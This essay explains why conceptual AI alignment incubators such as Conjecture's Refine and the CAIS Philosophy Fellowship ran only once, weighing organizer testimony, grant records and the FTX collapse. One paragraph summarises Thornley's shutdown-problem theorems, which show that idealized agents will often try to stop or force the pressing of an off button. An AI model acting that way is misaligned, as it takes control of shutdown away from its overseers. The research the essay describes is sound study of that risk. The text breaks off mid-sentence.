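# Why conceptual alignment incubators closed after one or two cohorts

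## What these incubators were and what it means for one to close

A conceptual alignment incubator is a short program that tries to turn newcomers into independent researchers on the theory of AI alignment. A handful have appeared since 2022, most of them small, and some ran once and stopped. Refine, at the London AI company Conjecture, took five people through a single three-month round in 2022. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, supported a dozen philosophers for most of 2023 and has not listed a second group. Possible explanations include shortages of money and mentors. How well each explanation fits the evidence depends a good deal on which programs count as incubators and what counts as closing.

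### Conceptual alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking their work. Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train or probe a current model, change something and measure the result. Conceptual alignment research tries to clarify what the problem is and what a solution would look like, mainly through argument, definition and mathematics. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of drafts from the CAIS program, describes its subject as "imprecise, nebulous, hard-to-define problems".

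A paper by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, a CAIS fellow, is an example of this kind of research. CAIS lists it among the program's output as *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*. Suppose an AI agent has an off button. Its developers want it to shut down when someone presses the button, to leave the button alone otherwise, and to do its job well in the meantime. Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop the button being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. The proof involves no experiments on models. It gives designers a list of conditions, at least one of which a safe agent will probably have to break.

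Thornley's paper belongs to agent foundations, the branch of conceptual research that studies the goals, reasoning and decisions of idealized agents. An idealized agent is a mathematical object with preferences and choices, not a particular piece of software. Much conceptual work doesn't study such agents. Two other CAIS fellows, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, argued in a journal article that agents built on language models reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is a claim about a real kind of system. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, has worked largely by argument on the kinds of systems that companies already build.

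*Research Talks*, the notice for a July 2026 lecture in Finland, summarizes the usual argument for starting from theory rather than from experiments on existing models. The argument is that alignment probably has to work on the first try, on systems that may differ in kind from present ones, so it makes sense to start from the properties those systems should have. This is much less persuasive to someone who expects future systems to resemble current ones. The incubators' organizers mostly found it persuasive, or at least thought that too few people were starting from theory.

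### Incubators and their neighbors

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes Refine as a research incubator, a program that helps potential researchers develop their own ideas, modeled on startup incubators such as Y Combinator. Participants would look for a research bet, an unproven direction that seems promising enough to try for some months, rather than join a direction that others already trusted.

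Refine, for example, planned two weeks of reading and debate about the history of science and how one could know anything about alignment in advance. For the other ten weeks, participants would bring ideas to the organizer, Adam Shimi, and go through each idea's assumptions, useful part and limits with him. If an idea could not be developed further, or was not a priority, the participant would write up what they had learned and start on another. Otherwise, their next discussion would take up the questions the last one had raised. At the end, established researchers would look at the results, and Conjecture would help participants apply for grants or find jobs.

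An apprenticeship program gives participants a mentor and a place on the mentor's existing agenda. The largest in the field is MATS, called SERI MATS in its first years. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker for individuals and small projects, gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022 for an eight-week round. The fund's payout report for the period, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists seven mentors at that stage, including the conceptual researchers John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger.

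Conjecture called this the "accelerated PhD" model and argued that people who learn the field from a mentor also pick up the mentor's way of seeing the problem, which makes it hard for them to try anything very different. Refine instead used a generalist mentor, who could criticize almost any approach without steering people toward one. The complaint has some merit, but the distinction between the two models isn't sharp. Bergal and colleagues report that many MATS participants later won grants for independent projects, so an apprenticeship can also produce independent researchers. The models differ in who chooses the research question during the program.

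A summer school is easier to distinguish from an incubator because people come to learn and aren't expected to leave with a research agenda. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague, for example, consists of four days of talks, workshops and discussion, according to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025), which announced the school's fifth edition.

Finally, an individual grant gives a researcher money but no program. The LTFF gave Wentworth $180,000 in September 2022 for a year of his own research. In February 2023 it gave $30,000 to Tamsin Leake, who had just been through Refine, for six months of work on agent foundations and related topics. A grantee like Leake has no cohort (the group that goes through a program together), no curriculum and usually no host organization (the body that supplies an incubator's staff, office, legal status or administration). A funder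 may therefore support conceptual work generously through many individual grants even when no incubator exists.

### The programs

Two programs fit the definition well, one fits it in intention, and three fit it only loosely.

Refine fits the category by construction. The only oddity in its record is the funding. Conjecture names the LTFF as the funder, but none of the 2022 grants that the fund lists by name mentions Refine. In March 2022 the fund did grant Jessica Cooper $234,121 to try out a new London organization meant to multiply the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. Conjecture traces the idea for Refine partly to a project for an independent lab with Cooper, so that grant may have funded Refine under an earlier plan. The fund also left out 52 grantees who asked not to appear in public reports, and Refine could be one of them.

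The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship fits nearly as well. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered philosophy PhD students and postdoctoral researchers $60,000 each, plus housing support, to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. The fellows had a cohort and a fixed term, and they were not there to carry out a mentor's agenda. But they were trained academics with careers to go back to, and CAIS wanted to build up a field inside university philosophy as well as produce research. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. The grant also covered a workshop and competition prizes, so the cost of the fellowship alone is unclear, but twelve awards of $60,000 would come to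 about half the total.

Of the programs considered here, only the Moonshot Alignment Program, from a small group called AI Plans, was designed as an incubator. Its organizer wanted participants to work directly on the hard part of alignment for up to five weeks. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* reports that 298 people signed up and about 15 took part. Because the program was so small and short, it is weak evidence about whether incubators can last.

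AFFINE, a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau in spring 2026, sits closer to a school. Its main purpose, according to *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, was to give promising newcomers a deep understanding of large pieces of the problem. AFFINE advertised thirty places and a long list of mentors, one of whom, Linda Linsefors, had been a participant in Refine. The organizers also wanted to follow the seminar with eleven months of fellowship, which would have brought the whole much nearer to an incubator. As of February 2026, Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* shows, a private funder had covered the seminar and they were still raising money for the rest. (Manifund is a website where small projects ask for donations and grants.)

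PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, runs a summer fellowship for academics who study intelligence in natural systems and want to apply what they know to AI. Conjecture described it as aiming for diversity in the field, not directly for new conceptual researchers or even necessarily new approaches. It therefore only loosely fits the category of conceptual alignment incubator, but it is a useful comparison because it started in the same year as Refine and kept going.

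The Groundless Alignment Residency fits the term "incubator" least well. In *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025*, Prasad asked for $30,000 to house a group of fellows together for three or four weeks, probably in India. The fellows already had an agenda, Live Theory, and were building software prototypes for it, so the residency was more a working retreat for an existing team than a way to start new researchers off. It had raised $15,000, which Manifund's *Where regrantors give* dates to October 2025 and attributes to the researcher Richard Ngo.

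| Program | Dates | Length | Host | Funder | Participants | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | August–October 2022 | 3 months | Conjecture | LTFF | 5 | Closed after one cohort |
| CAIS Philosophy Fellowship | January–August 2023 | 7 months | CAIS | Open Philanthropy, through Good Ventures | About 12 | No second cohort listed |
| Moonshot Alignment Program | About 2025 | Up to 5 weeks | AI Plans | None named | About 15, of 298 who signed up | Organizer intends another round |
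| AFFINE seminar | 28 April–28 May 2026 | 1 month | AFFINE's own team | A private funder; $5,000 from Ngo | 30 | Active, next seminar in preparation |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Yearly since 2022 | About 3 months | PIBBSS | LTFF, Open Philanthropy and others | Varies by year | Running |
| Groundless Alignment Residency | Planned for 2025 | 3–4 weeks | Prasad's team | Ngo | At least 4 named fellows | Unknown |

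Six programs is a very small sample, and only two of them, Refine and the CAIS fellowship, fit the category well and have apparently ended. Each ran one cohort. None of the six is known to have closed after exactly two. The list also favors programs whose organizers wrote about them. An incubator that closed before anyone posted about it would leave almost no trace, and such incubators may well be the ones that closed soonest because of money or exhaustion.

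### Five kinds of closing

An incubator that ran only once may have ended in one of several ways. Perhaps its organizers planned only one round, in which case there is no failure to explain. Perhaps they hoped to run more and then decided against it. A funder may have turned down their application. A larger program may have absorbed the incubator by taking over its staff, participants or teaching. Or the organizers may have just stopped mentioning it.

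Silence differs from the other four items on this list because it describes the evidence rather than the event. Each silent case presumably belongs under one or more of the other four, and someone presumably knows which. Silence still needs its own category, because otherwise it is tempting to assign each silent case to whichever explanation one already favors.

Refine ended because Conjecture decided not to repeat it. It was not planned as a one-off, since in July 2022 Conjecture was writing about a "first cohort" and about where to find people for later ones. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published on 24 November 2022, rules out a new cohort for the foreseeable future, partly because MATS was doing well at a similar job. MATS did not absorb the program, though. Shimi wrote only that MATS seemed open to using some of Refine's ideas.

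CAIS gave no public reason for not running a second philosophy fellowship in 2024. In the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Oliver Zhang had told a prospective applicant that if all went well CAIS "would be excited to run this again next year". CAIS's review of 2023, *AISN #28* (2023), reports the fellowship as a success, with 21 papers, and does not mention a second one. In 2026 CAIS opened a three-month fellowship for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations, and presented it as building on the philosophers' program. Because it came three years later, was for other disciplines, and is described by CAIS as the first iteration of a new fellowship, it is only arguably a late form of absorption.

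Moonshot may not have closed. The organizer's account includes many plans for next time, such as promising feedback to fewer applicants and announcing the program at least three months ahead. Its status is unknown until a second round happens or plainly does not. The Groundless residency's status is also unknown, for a weaker reason. It received half its budget, and there is no record of whether the fellows ever met in one place. AFFINE and PIBBSS are open. In Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, the AFFINE team asks for money to recruit mentors for the next seminar, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records $1,686,290 for that year's PIBBSS fellowship.

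Three of the five kinds of closure have no documented cases: the planned one-off, the refused grant and absorption. The lack of documented refused grants is weak evidence that they are rare, since hardly anyone publishes a rejection.

### Four tests for a proposed cause

There are so few cases that nearly any explanation for why incubators close will fit at least one of them. Four questions make it harder to accept an explanation just because it is plausible.

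The timing test is whether the supposed cause came before the decision. Applying it requires a date for the decision, which organizers rarely give. Shimi's post shows that Conjecture had decided by 24 November 2022, but not how much earlier. For CAIS there is no date at all. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) records that the fellowship's main funder gave CAIS about a year of final operating support that October, roughly two months after the fellows were due to finish. The funder's exit could have ended plans for a second cohort, but not if CAIS had already dropped them over the summer.

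The testimony test is whether the organizer or the funder named the cause. Organizers know more than anyone else about why they stopped, so a named reason deserves substantial but not full weight. People who hope to work with the same funders and hosts again have reason to be tactful, and Shimi's explanation appeared on the website of the company that hosted the program. A cause that nobody named may still have contributed, but showing that it did requires other evidence.

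The records test is whether documents made for other purposes, mainly lists of grants, contain evidence of the cause. Such lists are poor evidence that a project failed to get money, because they leave out rejected applications. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF approved 37.4% of the applications it received, counting those it rejected without a full review. Bergal and colleagues list the successful applicants, except those who asked for privacy, but not the others, who were well over half of the total. An incubator could therefore have applied for a second year of funding and been rejected without any public list recording it.

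The comparison test checks whether other programs survived the same pressure and whether any closed without facing it. Refine and PIBBSS are the most useful pair because both drew on the LTFF in 2022 and only PIBBSS continued. Trouble at that fund is therefore not enough to explain why a program would stop. It could still have mattered to Refine, because PIBBSS also had money from Open Philanthropy from March 2023, and a second funder would help a program survive such trouble. Comparing two programs can disprove a claim that some cause always closes incubators, but it can't show how often the cause does so. With only one explained closure and one unexplained one, the other three tests can't establish that rate either, however carefully they are applied.

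## Refine: a missed goal and larger programs that took over its role

Refine is the only program of this kind whose organizer has publicly explained why it stopped. Adam Shimi gave three reasons: running it properly would take more effort, MATS was already doing a similar job well, and his own research mattered more. He thought it needed more effort because, by his count, none of the five participants had reached the goal he had set. The missed goal and the growth of MATS probably both contributed to the closure, but neither seems enough to explain it without Shimi's view that his time was better spent on research.

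### Why Shimi wanted an incubator

Shimi saw no existing approach to alignment that looked like a full solution. In the plan Conjecture published in July 2022, he argued from the history of science that many important discoveries grew out of many partial attempts rather than from one genius who saw through the irrelevant details. Most such attempts are wrong, but some are wrong in a way that teaches people something, and Shimi called those productive mistakes. On this view, a field with only a few approaches needs more of them, even if each new one will probably fail.

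Besides the influence of mentors, he blamed mistaken ideas about what the work required. Many newcomers believed they had to read the whole literature first, or master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning. People who started on their own also got almost no feedback, because the main way to get it was to ask other researchers, and beginners usually didn't know any.

An incubator can supply feedback, but it may not be able to supply variety quickly. Shimi wanted more researchers like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Agendas like theirs take years, and Refine had three months to get people started on something comparable. Bergal and colleagues record that the LTFF supported Kosoy in late 2020 and again in April 2023, the second time for two more years of work on the same theory.

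### How the program ran

Shimi's first plan, from earlier in 2022, gave one month to models of the alignment problem, covering what the problem is, which approaches people had tried, and what each assumed. The other two months were for research bets. By the end, each participant was supposed to have one bet that deserved another six months of work and a grant to fund it. By July, Shimi had cut the opening month to two weeks.

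The stipend was about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing. At that rate, five stipends for three months come to roughly $45,000. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the cohort and had supported Shimi before. Its *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for a year of his own alignment research, to help him move from theoretical computer science.

Conjecture handled the administration. The cohort began in France for administrative reasons and then moved to the company's London office. Participants didn't have to work on Conjecture's research or stay in touch with the company afterwards. The only mentor was Shimi, who also led Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied how researchers could make progress on a problem like alignment.

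Shimi looked first for participants who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good startup founders. He ranked unusual ideas second and knowledge of alignment last. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four were from continental Europe and one was from Southeast Asia. Two already had close contact with the field, two had thought about alignment a good deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

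The participants published throughout the program, on designated blog post days. In a progress note, *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, Shimi explained that he was mostly pushing them to generate and revise ideas, and that the program would focus much more on legibility in October, its last month. Much of what they published was therefore early thinking, shared to get comments.

### What the five had done by November

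Shimi's retrospective, which Conjecture published on 24 November 2022, gives the results without names:

- Two participants were pursuing research bets of their own, though neither bet was radically different from established approaches.
- One was still building a bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means bringing people into the field and supporting them there.
- One felt a need for more training before working on alignment directly.

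Refine's stated goal was to create conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Shimi scored the cohort 0 out of 5 on that goal and wrote that the pilot had failed.

He was much happier with the rest. The participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and he found some of them exciting. Ruby and Bagiński's *Refine*, the forum's index page for the program, lists several, including Bricman's proposal to tie an AI's internal representations to human ones and a post by Chin on treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem. In the exit survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had helped them more than what they would otherwise have been doing.

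The five people who answered Shimi's survey had reason to be generous, since he had just spent three months helping them. Still, their answers make it unlikely that Refine closed because its participants disliked it. Shimi also reported that several alignment researchers thought the participants had come away with a deep understanding of the problem. He added in a footnote that some participants had worked in alignment before they arrived, and that he had received negative feedback as well.

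The score of zero depends a lot on the standard used. Shimi's original plan required only a bet that deserved six more months and some funding, and at least two participants seem to have come close to that. Bergal and colleagues list a grant of $50,182 to Bricman in November 2022 for a year's work on AI safety via debate, and Leake's grant followed in February. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, was already an established idea. A program can therefore do quite well at producing fundable independent researchers and still score zero on radical novelty.

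It is also unclear how much of the scoring anyone besides Shimi did. In July, five established researchers (Wentworth, Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Steve Byrnes and Ramana Kumar) had agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Shimi's retrospective mentions feedback from alignment researchers in general but does not report a verdict from any of the five.

### What Shimi thought had gone wrong

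Conjecture's retrospective attributes the failure to a "lack of optimization", by which Shimi meant that he had not pushed hard enough toward the goal at any stage. For outreach, he had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers. The applicants were alike in many ways, and linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. He thought PIBBSS had done better, though it too had trouble reaching social scientists.

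His second complaint was about selection. To do independent conceptual research straight after a short program, a person has to have ideas, notice and correct mistakes, cope with the emotional and material strain, and want to start at once. Most participants did well on most of these, but each needed to improve on at least one.

These two repairs are hard to combine. A sociologist from outside the community would bring a new angle, but is less likely to want to drop everything for conceptual alignment research and live on short grants. People who meet both requirements are probably rare, and finding them would take a serious search, which supports Shimi's claim that a proper second attempt would need more effort than the first.

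The third fault was in the program. Participants had spent much of their time discussing two of Shimi's ideas about alignment and getting feedback on their own. He now thought they should have started by building a detailed model of the problem. He wanted explicit exercises, an early effort to find as many holes as possible in existing models, and a quick tour of the state of the art. With that background, participants would have needed much less help to make their ideas relevant to alignment.

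Much of this resembles the opening month that Shimi had cut in half before the program started. It is also hard to reconcile with his original argument, because more teaching about the field could make newcomers' ideas less varied if they absorb too much of its way of seeing things. Conjecture (2022), reviewing its first eight months, reported that most participants named immersion in the field and a better grasp of the hard parts of alignment as the main benefit of Refine. Perhaps a generalist who teaches people to attack every approach can give them knowledge of the field without its habits of thought, but Refine's one cohort mostly went without such teaching, so its results can't show whether this works.

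### The argument for stopping

Shimi's reasons work best as premises of a single argument:

1. Refine had missed its goal, and a version that fully aimed at the goal would take more effort.
2. MATS was doing a great job of expanding conceptual alignment research, and its organizers seemed open to using some of Refine's ideas.
3. The epistemology team's research was more fundamental and more neglected than field-building.

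These premises support only the conclusion that Shimi shouldn't run another cohort. They explain the end of Refine only if nobody else would run it either, and Shimi didn't argue for that. In July he had hoped for several generalist mentors and had even imagined scaling up the program in a decentralized way, but he was the only mentor it ever had.

In July, before the cohort met, Conjecture announced that if Refine produced exciting research and researchers, repeating and scaling it would become one of the company's priorities. If not, Conjecture would learn what it could and try other options. In November the company did roughly what it had said it would, so the missed goal was probably a real cause of the decision and not just an excuse given afterward.

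But a missed goal does not always close a program. The organizer of the Moonshot Alignment Program also called it a failure but still planned another round, so the missed goal alone cannot explain why Refine's organizer stopped.

### What one cohort of five can show

Zero successes among five participants rules out very little. Suppose a program like Refine turns one participant in ten into a researcher with a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate for such a small program. A cohort of five would still produce no such researcher 59% of the time, and three cohorts would produce none about one time in five. The result does count against very high success rates, because if half of all participants succeeded, a cohort would have no successes only about 3% of the time.

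These figures treat the participants as independent draws, but they weren't fully independent. They shared a mentor and curriculum, and Shimi had found them through the same few channels. If the recruiting was at fault, it affected all five, and their results are even weaker evidence of what a better version of Refine could do.

Shimi also made his judgment only a few weeks after the program ended, and a new agenda can be hard to recognize even after years. Oliver Habryka evaluated a 2023 LTFF grant to Kosoy, one of the researchers whom Shimi held up as a model. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka admitted that he had engaged relatively little with Kosoy's central theory and had found nobody else who could explain it to him fairly straightforwardly. He relied mainly on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. An alignment researcher who discussed Refine with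 Shimi thought his test too harsh, because even a program that did everything right would mostly produce variations on existing approaches and only occasionally find a new direction.

Some participants' later careers look better than the November score. Leake founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations. *Orthogonal* names the nonprofit's main agenda as QACI, a plan for giving an AI a goal, written in mathematics, that refers to the answers a person would give in hypothetical situations. Of the five participants, Leake probably came nearest to the original target. The work may still not count as radically different, since Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared the view of AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organization with long experience in agent foundations.

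Gietelink Oldenziel is now executive director of Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment. In April 2026, Iliad ran its first Intensive, a training course in London for about 16 people. *Iliad education roles*, a job advertisement from its director of education, also mentions a fellowship and "new incubated research bets", which is very close to how Shimi used to describe Refine. In another 2026 post, Gietelink Oldenziel announced three more cohorts of the fellowship, all starting before the end of the year.

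Linsefors is also still active in the field and is listed as an AFFINE mentor. It is less clear what Bricman and Chin do now, though Chin wrote a newcomer's guide to technical AI safety around the time of the retrospective.

At least two of the five were still active in the field four years later, and a third had started an organization with its own agenda. It is unclear how much of this is due to Refine, because two participants already knew the field well when they arrived and there is no comparison group of similar applicants who weren't accepted. The later record makes it hard to call the cohort a failure overall. It is much weaker evidence that Refine met its original goal, because most of the participants' visible later work is field-building or research within known branches.

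### Whether MATS replaced Refine

Four months before he cited MATS as a reason to stop, Shimi had argued that MATS, with its established agendas, didn't solve the problem Refine was meant to address. A reader commenting on Conjecture's retrospective raised a similar objection and added that MATS recruited almost entirely from the usual communities. These objections raised the question of whether there was now a gap that somebody should fill with a second Refine.

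Shimi answered that he had shared some of his ideas with the MATS organizers, including the value of productive mistakes and a basic reading list on the history of science. He expected a future round to use them. He also had the impression that MATS was trying to give participants a broader view of the field than their own mentor's. The main thing he didn't expect MATS to do was reach very different kinds of people, and he had some hope that PIBBSS would.

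He added that when he first thought of Refine, most of these programs either didn't exist or were not well established. Part of his frustration had been that people outside America had nothing to join in person, and that no program spent much time on conceptual alignment. He wrote that MATS and PIBBSS were now fixing both problems, along with other programs such as ARENA, a course that trains engineers for alignment work.

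MATS grew very quickly. Bergal and colleagues list a $3,600 grant in February 2022 for Oliver Zhang to run a mentorship program in alignment theory with Hubinger. Four months later, the fund granted $316,000 for MATS, with Hubinger again among the mentors. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says on his website that it has supported 446 researchers. By comparison, five people a year adds very little to the number of newcomers.

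But MATS took over only one of Refine's two roles. It gave newcomers a place to meet researchers and learn about alignment, increasingly in Europe as well as America. It did not take on Refine's other role of helping people with no set agenda find a radically new one. If anything, MATS had moved away from that. Another commenter on the retrospective, who had taken part in the MATS pilot in 2021–22, remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than the later rounds. In 2024 a MATS team member said that the program wanted to keep supporting novel ideas where it could, but that it wasn't Refine.

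Conjecture's conduct is better evidence than Shimi's praise that other programs replaced Refine. The week it ended Refine, Conjecture reported that it was the fiscal sponsor of a MATS cohort in London and of ARENA, meaning it lent them its legal status and administration. It called this "a bright spot". The company was still willing to host training for new alignment researchers in London, but it was now hosting other people's programs instead of its own.

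Even so, a small program doesn't have to close because a larger one grows. PIBBSS faced the same growth at MATS, and the LTFF gave it $180,200 in June 2022 and $100,000 in March 2023, both times to take on more fellows. PIBBSS had a clear specialty, in academics from other fields, and a team that wanted to continue. Refine also had a specialty, but Shimi no longer wanted to be the one pursuing it. In 2026, a Refine participant's organization was starting to incubate research bets again, which also suggests that MATS hadn't completely filled the gap.

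### Shimi's time and his doubts about the goal

The third premise matters most, because if Shimi's research was worth much more than any field-building he could do, he had reason to stop even after a good first cohort. In Conjecture's retrospective, he described himself as worse at field-building than almost every field-builder he knew. His distinctive contribution was his ideas, which he could share without running a program.

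In July, Shimi had argued that Refine and the epistemology team would help each other, because people who studied the history and philosophy of science would make good generalist mentors. By November, the two were competing for his time. The same skills suited him to both mentoring and research, but he had to divide his working hours between them.

In 2022 it was hard to tell whether the research deserved the time. The day before Shimi's post appeared, Conjecture gave the epistemology team full credit for taking on philosophical questions that few others were working on, but judged that its work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". This assessment supports the claim that the research was neglected but does little to show that it would succeed, and neglect alone did not make it a better use of time than a second cohort.

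Shimi also came to doubt the goal itself. He wrote that creating new researchers leaves the next generation to answer the central question of what people actually need to do to solve alignment. If there is plenty of time, that can be a good investment, because researchers go on to train others. It can make sense even when time is short, for somebody with no ideas of their own. Shimi believed that time was short and that he had a plan.

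This doubt seems to conflict with his second reason, because if producing new researchers is a poor goal, it shouldn't matter much that MATS is good at it. The two are consistent if Shimi meant that the field needs some people to train newcomers but that he shouldn't be one of them, which is how the retrospective ends. In that case, the score of 0 out of 5 looks less decisive. Even if two participants had produced radically new agendas, Shimi might still have gone back to his research, and Conjecture would have needed another mentor. A better result might also have kept him from doubting the goal. He said he had come to doubt it, but not whether that was before or after he saw the results.

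### How complete the stated reasons are

Shimi was unusually frank in calling his own program a failure by its main measure, when he could have led with the survey and the 25 posts. But someone can be frank about results without mentioning a budget or a disagreement with an employer, and the company's review contains a possible motive that he left out.

In that review, Conjecture said that with limited funding it would focus more on one unifying agenda, although it still believed the field needed a larger portfolio of bets. Refine existed to widen that portfolio, and a company that had just decided to narrow its own research had less reason to spend staff time on an incubator for other people's ideas. Conjecture also called field-building "instrumental to alignment but not direct progress", and a day later Shimi wrote that he had grown suspicious of goals that looked so instrumental.

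None of this contradicts what Shimi wrote. The company also reported that Refine had worked better as field-building than as research and had fallen short of its goal, and neither account mentions a failed grant application or a quarrel. The researcher who found Shimi's test too harsh talked to him about Refine some time after it closed, and recalled that Shimi didn't think there was much to add to his post. If money or company strategy also played a part, Shimi either didn't think it important or preferred not to discuss it.

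## The FTX collapse and the money available afterwards

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm had become a major funder of AI safety work. Thirteen days after the filing, Conjecture published Shimi's reasons for not repeating Refine. The evidence connecting the two events is weak. Refine's money came from another funder, which was still making grants, and Shimi never mentioned money. The collapse made grants harder to get for much of 2023. It may also have discouraged people from starting new programs, though that would have left few records.

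### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation made its AI safety grants mainly through the Future Fund. The fund launched in February 2022 to fund ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, according to *Future Fund* (2022), a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022), a brief item on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, reports that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion.

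Only part of that would have gone to alignment, and a smaller part to training programs. But even the lower figure was about eight times the $12 million that the LTFF paid out in 2022, according to Linch (2023), one of its managers. In the summer of 2022, an organizer whom the LTFF turned down could reasonably hope to find money elsewhere.

The Future Fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, in which they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They could no longer process any grants.

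### How the collapse could have closed an incubator

The FTX collapse didn't cut off funding for Refine's only cohort, which the LTFF had funded and which was already over. The CAIS fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, started in January 2023 as planned. The simplest way the collapse could have closed an incubator was by cancelling its grant. An incubator that had hired staff on a promise from the Future Fund would have lost its budget within a week.

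Grantees also risked having to give money back, because a US bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed. Refine had no such gift to return, but FTX had paid CAIS about $6.5 million in 2022. In October 2023, the estate asked the bankruptcy court to let it demand records of those payments. CAIS has never linked this to the philosophy fellowship, and it may have dropped the idea of a second round months before that request, though a claim of that size could make any nonprofit careful about new programs.

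Refine's clearest tie to FTX was through its host, Conjecture, which named Bankman-Fried among seven of its investors when it introduced itself in April 2022. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million that year, but it is unclear how much came from him. An investor's bankruptcy does less immediate damage than a donor's, because the company normally keeps the cash it has already received and the estate takes over the shares. Conjecture stood to lose any further investment from him, and perhaps the confidence of other investors.

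Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work*, published on 23 November 2022, advertised more than nine jobs with a December application deadline, which suggests the company had not run out of cash. But it also described alignment funding as heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events". Conjecture had taken much longer than it expected to raise money from the usual alignment funders, and wished it had started building products and courting venture capitalists sooner. A shortage of money could therefore have counted against a second cohort even if FTX had not collapsed.

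Funders also continued to pay Conjecture to bring people into the field after the collapse. Bergal and colleagues list an LTFF grant of $72,827 in February 2023 for a two-day workshop that introduced alignment researchers to AI researchers and entrepreneurs from Japan. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program* reproduces the record of a later Open Philanthropy grant of $223,569 for Conjecture to host the engineering course ARENA.

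These grants show that field-building at Conjecture was still fundable. The LTFF manager who assessed the workshop had reservations about Conjecture's leadership and worried that a grant for an attractive project would free the company's own money for something less useful. He approved the grant even though these doubts led him to value it at about a quarter of what he otherwise would have. A second Refine might have been rejected after the same discount, because the first had just missed its main goal.

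### When Conjecture made the decision

Conjecture had made a second cohort depend on the results of the first, which was due to finish in October. It announced on 23 November that there would be no second cohort, so it probably made the decision between the last weeks of the program and that date. FTX collapsed in the second week of November. If Conjecture had already decided by then, the collapse can't have been the cause, but neither of the company's two posts dates the decision more precisely.

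In Conjecture's account of Refine, Shimi called his team's research more fundamental and neglected than field-building, "at least in the current climate". The phrase seems more likely to refer to all the new training programs, which he praised in the same post, than to FTX's collapse. In November 2022, "climate" could easily have meant the funding climate, but he was comparing how neglected the two kinds of work were, and a sudden loss of money would have left field-building more neglected than before.

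Adam Shimi also didn't mention money when a reader asked about a second Refine, though it would have been natural to say there that nobody could afford one. He may have preferred not to discuss his employer's finances in public, but funding was a widespread concern that month, and blaming it would have been less embarrassing than scoring his own program at zero.

A second cohort would also have been cheap, costing about $45,000 in stipends plus travel, housing and Shimi's time. In November alone, the LTFF approved grants worth about ten times those stipends, including one to a Refine participant. The collapse was therefore probably at most a minor cause of Refine's closure.

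### What the remaining funders did

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it expected many of the Future Fund's grantees to apply to it. On 10 November, it paused most new longtermist commitments, meaning grants to protect the long-run future, such as those for AI safety and biosecurity. It continued to honor existing commitments and made some urgent grants. It said it would have had to raise its standards anyway, because a stock market fall had reduced its assets while the number of people seeking grants kept growing.

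The pause lasted until about the end of December. To set a new standard, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-affiliated funders, into tiers. They then calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, published in January 2023, reports that about 40% of its own past grantmaking, by dollars, would meet the new standard outright. Another 30% would qualify under certain conditions, such as being quick to investigate. Its best estimate was that 55% of the total would still get funding.

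A program that had been an average grantee in early 2022 could have become a doubtful one a year later without getting any worse. Open Philanthropy still expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, but the number of good applications had grown faster than the budget. Across all causes, including global health, it recommended over $650 million in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, and by the end of 2023 it put its annual giving above $750 million.

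The LTFF raised its bar too. By its own ratings, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. Adding up the dated grants in the report by Bergal and colleagues gives a rough picture of what happened month by month:

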